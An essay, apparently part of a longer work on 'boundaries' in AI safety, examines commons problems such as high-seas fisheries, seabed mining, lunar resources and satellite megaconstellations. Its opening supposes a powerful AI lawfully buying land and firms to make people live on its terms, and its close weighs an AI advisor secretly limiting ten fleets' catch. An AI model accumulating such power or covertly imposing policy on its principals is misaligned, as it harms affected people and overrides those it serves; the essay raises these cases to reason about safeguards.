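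A powerful AI could use lawful procedures to gain nearly everything it might have taken by trespassing. It could buy up a district plot by plot, make hostile bids for the local employers and write the city's plan for expropriating anyone who refused to sell. Each step might be legal, yet the people affected would end up living on the AI's terms. Designers can reduce this danger by letting an AI carry out such procedures only for someone entitled to start them, and by barring it from acquiring land or companies for itself. That limit would be hard to reconcile with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property, since an owner can normally use its money to buy more.

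## The high seas, outer space and other things no one owns

No boundary encloses the open ocean, the air or the orbits around the Earth. Each is a commons, a resource that no single owner or state may close to others. An AI can help ruin a commons without entering anyone's territory or touching anyone's property.

### Ten fleets in one fishery

Suppose ten fleets share a fishery in the open ocean, and each has an AI agent that strictly respects boundaries. An extra boat would earn its owner 10. It would also leave fewer fish for everyone, which would cost the ten fleets 20 in total, or 2 each. The owner bears only its own 2, so it gains 8. Each fleet's result depends on what the others do:

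| | The other nine add no boats | The other nine add one boat each |
|---|---|---|
| This fleet adds no boat | 0 | −18 |
| This fleet adds one boat | 8 | −10 |

Each of the ten fleets gains 8 by adding a boat, whatever the others do. So all ten add one, and each ends up 10 worse off than if none had. A fish in the open sea belongs to nobody until someone catches it, so no fleet has stolen anything, and no boat has entered foreign waters. The biologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons.

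The bargaining argument for boundaries doesn't help the fleets much either. A state can fall back on its own territory if talks fail, but a fleet that leaves the talks still loses 18 to the others' boats. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* saw the same problem in space, where it is hard to say what the fallback should be for unclaimed resources.

Language models have failed in a similar way. In a 2024 experiment called GovSim, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had copies of a model share a simulated lake, pasture or river for up to a year. The fish left in the lake doubled every month up to a limit, so the group could have fished forever by leaving half. Most models used up the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. They did considerably better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone did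 the same. Newer models may consider this without being prompted, but a rule about boundaries wouldn't require them to.

### Fish, minerals and the Moon

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a coastal state controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. The high seas lie beyond that limit, and no state may claim them. Ships from any state may fish there, but their governments must cooperate to conserve the stocks.

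The convention treats minerals on the deep seabed differently, as the "common heritage of mankind". A company may mine them only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, a body in Jamaica that is supposed to share the benefits among countries. By 2025 the authority had issued about 30 contracts for exploration but none for commercial mining, because its members hadn't agreed on the rules.

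A 2023 agreement on biodiversity fills some of the gaps in the law of the high seas. Its parties can create protected areas there, and they must assess the environmental effects of new activities and share benefits from the genes of marine organisms. It took effect on January 17, 2026, and had 100 parties by September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The parties will first meet in January 2027, and only they may vote. The agreement leaves existing fishing bodies and the seabed authority in charge of their own subjects, so it won't by itself stop the ten fleets.

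The United States never joined the 1982 convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining, and days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine the Pacific seabed under a 1980 US law. Under that law, the United States claims no sovereignty over the seabed and treats mining as something anyone may do on the high seas, like fishing. Leticia Carvalho, the head of the seabed authority, objected that mining without its approval would violate international law.

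The dispute was still open in early December 2026. The US ocean agency, NOAA, had certified The Metals Company's application to explore, and two conservation groups sued on September 30 because NOAA had not published the supporting studies, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting...* (2026). *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that the company expects a decision on both exploration and mining by mid-December. A second firm says that NOAA has found its Pacific application in "substantial compliance" with the rules, according to *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026).

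American officials have a much clearer right to sell access to the seabed near their own coasts. In November they awarded exploration leases there after a company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). That is about 19 cents an acre. Environmental groups oppose these leases too, but nobody disputes that the seabed is American.

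An AI agent that steers a mining machine in the Pacific can't follow the law of the place, as it could with the Cuban pajamas in Canada, because governments disagree about which law applies there. It can comply with both American law and the stricter treaty by waiting, since American law doesn't require anyone to mine the seabed. The treaty has about 170 parties, so following it doesn't give one government a veto over everyone else, as following the stricter rule can in other cases.

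Space law resembles the law of the high seas. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), space, including the Moon, is "not subject to national appropriation" by sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. The treaty doesn't specify whether a company may own the ice it digs up. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to owning a fish without owning the sea. A 1979 treaty treats the Moon's resources more like the deep seabed's, but no country that launches people into space has joined it.

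The Artemis Accords, a nonbinding set of principles that the United States launched in 2020, adopt the American position. More than 55 countries have signed them, though not China or Russia. They state that extraction doesn't in itself amount to appropriation, and they allow temporary "safety zones" where operators should coordinate to avoid interfering with each other. Signatories must still respect free access to the whole Moon. But good sites for a base are scarce, because useful ice lies mostly in craters near the poles. The first operator at such a crater could keep others at a distance for years without claiming any land.

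### A million satellites

On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites that would serve as AI data centers. The company must have one satellite working by 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Eight other companies plan orbital data centers.

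SpaceX doesn't claim to own any part of space. Its competitor Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in SpaceX's license that it gives no rights to particular orbital shells, the layers in which satellites travel. SpaceX calls this a truism in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) and says it never sought exclusive access. It calculates that its satellites would fill only 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 km above the Earth, leaving room for several systems of the same size.

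That figure makes the orbits look emptier than they would be. SpaceX's sample layout puts all its satellites into two layers with a combined thickness of about 114 km, out of 1,500 km. Satellites can collide even if they fill little of the available volume, as cars do on a highway. SpaceX has a good record of steering its satellites out of danger, and says that only one of its more than 10,000 in orbit is inactive. But if 0.5% of a million failed in orbit, everyone would have to avoid 5,000 dead satellites. The space lawyer Gregory Radisic similarly calls low Earth orbit "a shared, finite resource" in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

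The night sky is another shared resource. *Space data centers could end stargazing as we know it* (Novelly, 2026) reports a warning that large networks of data-center satellites could make stargazing nearly impossible. SpaceX aims to make its satellites slightly too faint for the naked eye, which would help people who stargaze without telescopes more than those who use them. If it fails, billions of people will lose a dark sky, even though no satellite will have entered any country's airspace.

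It is also unclear who could refuse permission on their behalf. The FCC regulates radio, and the satellites will mostly communicate by laser, so its approval covers only their backup radio links, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The commission ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX argues that the main US law on environmental review doesn't cover what satellites do in space. Radisic notes that the Outer Space Treaty makes the United States responsible for SpaceX's activities and requires "due regard" for other states, but no international body can withhold a license. *Millions of satellites orbiting Earth?* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that some astronomers hope for help from the International Court of Justice. The court's advisory opinions don't bind governments, though lawyers can cite them in national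 courts.

### Dividing it up, regulating it or letting users run it

One way to save a commons is to turn it into property. A single owner of a whole fishery would never add a boat that earned 10 at a full cost of 20, because the owner would bear all of that cost. Coastal states partly turned fisheries into property when they extended their control to 200 miles. Within those waters, some governments give each fishing business a tradable share of the total catch. In 2008, Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared more than 11,000 fisheries and found that those with such shares were about half as likely to have collapsed by 2003. Governments may have introduced shares mainly in fisheries that were already easier to manage, so the shares may explain only part of the difference.

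Dividing a resource also means deciding who gets it. Iceland allocated fishing quota based on what boats had caught in the early 1980s. Later fishermen had to buy or rent quota from people who had received it free, and in 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee found that this discriminated against two of them. Locke's condition, that whoever takes something must leave enough and as good for others, is hard to meet once every share has an owner. Some resources, such as the air, can't be divided at all because nobody can fence off a portion.

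Control by states or treaties, the alternative, has had one great success. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member has joined, countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It helped that few companies made the chemicals, that substitutes existed and that members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Treaties on high-seas fishing have fewer of these advantages. If nine fleets accept a limit and the tenth stays out, the tenth gains 8 at their expense.

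Enforcing limits may mean crossing a boundary. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, just outside Canada's 200-mile zone to protect a declining stock of Greenland halibut. Spain objected that only Spain had authority over its ships there, and took the case to the International Court of Justice, which found that it had no jurisdiction. An AI that policed a fishery would regularly have to choose between protecting the stock and respecting a state's authority over its ships. If it enforced the limits, it would often be acting against states that had never agreed to them.

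The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that users can sometimes manage a commons themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes about 100 fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who had come to blows over the best places to set their nets. They listed the sites, spaced so that nets at one would not block the fish from the next, and drew lots for them each September. Each day every boat moved to the next site, so everybody got a turn at the good ones. Cheating was easy to spot, because the fisher whose turn it was would find somebody else at the site.

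In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred people from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The village had not divided the pasture into private plots or waited for a government to run it.

Ostrom also studied failures, including fisheries elsewhere in Turkey where newcomers kept arriving and nobody could limit them. From these comparisons she drew eight principles common to arrangements that last:

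- There are clear limits on the resource and on who may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit share the costs.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offenses.
- Users have a cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government lets them organize.
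- For large resources, small groups work within larger ones.

The first principle calls for a boundary, as boundary proponents would want, but keeping outsiders away would not save the ten fleets, because they are all insiders. They also need monitoring and penalties. If the fleets detect half of all extra boats, a fine must exceed 16 to outweigh the gain of 8. If AI systems that read satellite images help them detect nearly every extra boat, a fine of 9 is enough. Better detection could make a large difference at sea. A 2024 study in *Nature* found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems.

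Ostrom's cases can't show how often users succeed, because she chose many of them for having lasted. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for her principles, though some critics thought strict membership limits suited certain communities badly.

It is much less clear that the principles would work for the whole planet. Ostrom and four colleagues described the difficulties in 1999. A global commons has far more users than a local one, and they are more diverse. New technology can change how people use it before they learn to manage it. Global rules usually need every country's agreement, so a single country can hold out for special treatment. Villages can copy a neighbor whose rules work better, but there is only one atmosphere to experiment on. Ostrom later argued that cities, regions and countries should act on climate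 without waiting for a global deal.

Orbits fall somewhere in between. Nine companies are few enough to negotiate, and they can watch each other. SpaceX already publishes where its satellites are going, and a July order from the FCC (2026) requires operators to share such data. The companies have a strong interest in avoiding collisions, so they might agree on traffic rules. They have much less reason to protect stargazers, who would not be part of the negotiations.

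### Small additions or a different foundation

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agrees that designers would have to specify clean air and water separately, along with "a tractably small set of other desiderata". If the set really is small, boundaries could still cover most of what designers need to specify.

Treating pollution as a boundary crossing, because smoke enters people's lungs, doesn't remove the need for the additions. A reader of the dialogue asks whether the carbon dioxide in one person's breath would then violate another's boundary. A rule against all emissions would forbid breathing, so the rule would have to prohibit only harmful amounts. That requires a view about how much the air can absorb and how to divide that capacity among its users, and a membrane doesn't determine either. Overfishing is even harder to treat as a crossing, because the extra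 boats put nothing into anyone.

An AI could also treat agreed shares as boundaries. Once the fleets have settled on a limit, the AI can respect it as it would a property line. This is a good rule where an agreement exists, but it doesn't help the fleets choose a limit, and there is no agreement yet on how bright the night sky may be.

Neyman adds a block on early claims to space. He imagines that in 1700 England had traded its parts of Canada to the other great powers for the whole galaxy beyond the Earth. Nobody today would honor that treaty. This is a convincing reason to reject early claims, but SpaceX intends to use the orbits without claiming them. An FCC notice (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as a "first step" toward a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power. A watchman that blocked only claims would let a company use up a resource it had never claimed.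 One that also blocked use would need rules for who may use what and when, and Neyman says he has no worked-out plan for opening space over time.

Whether these additions are small depends on what the boundaries are for. Dalrymple mainly wants to keep AI from harming or dominating people, and a short list that covered air, water, food and climate might be enough for that. A general guide to how an AI should treat nations, property and firms would need a much longer list, and the list would grow with technology. For example, nobody needed a rule about crowded orbits in 1950. For this wider purpose, the additions imply that boundaries are not the basic concept. In Alanya, the fishers had to decide who could fish and how to share the good places before it mattered whose site a boat was in.

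If no limit exists and an agent's owner wants an extra boat, the agent should at least explain what will happen if every fleet buys one and offer to help negotiate a limit. Refusing to order the boat would cost the owner 8 and save the other nine fleets only 2 each. The choice changes if one developer's model advises all ten fleets, because the model will probably give them all similar advice. It could then save the fishery by advising restraint, but it should do so openly, because secretly limiting the catch of ten competitors would impose a fishing policy that none of them had chosen.
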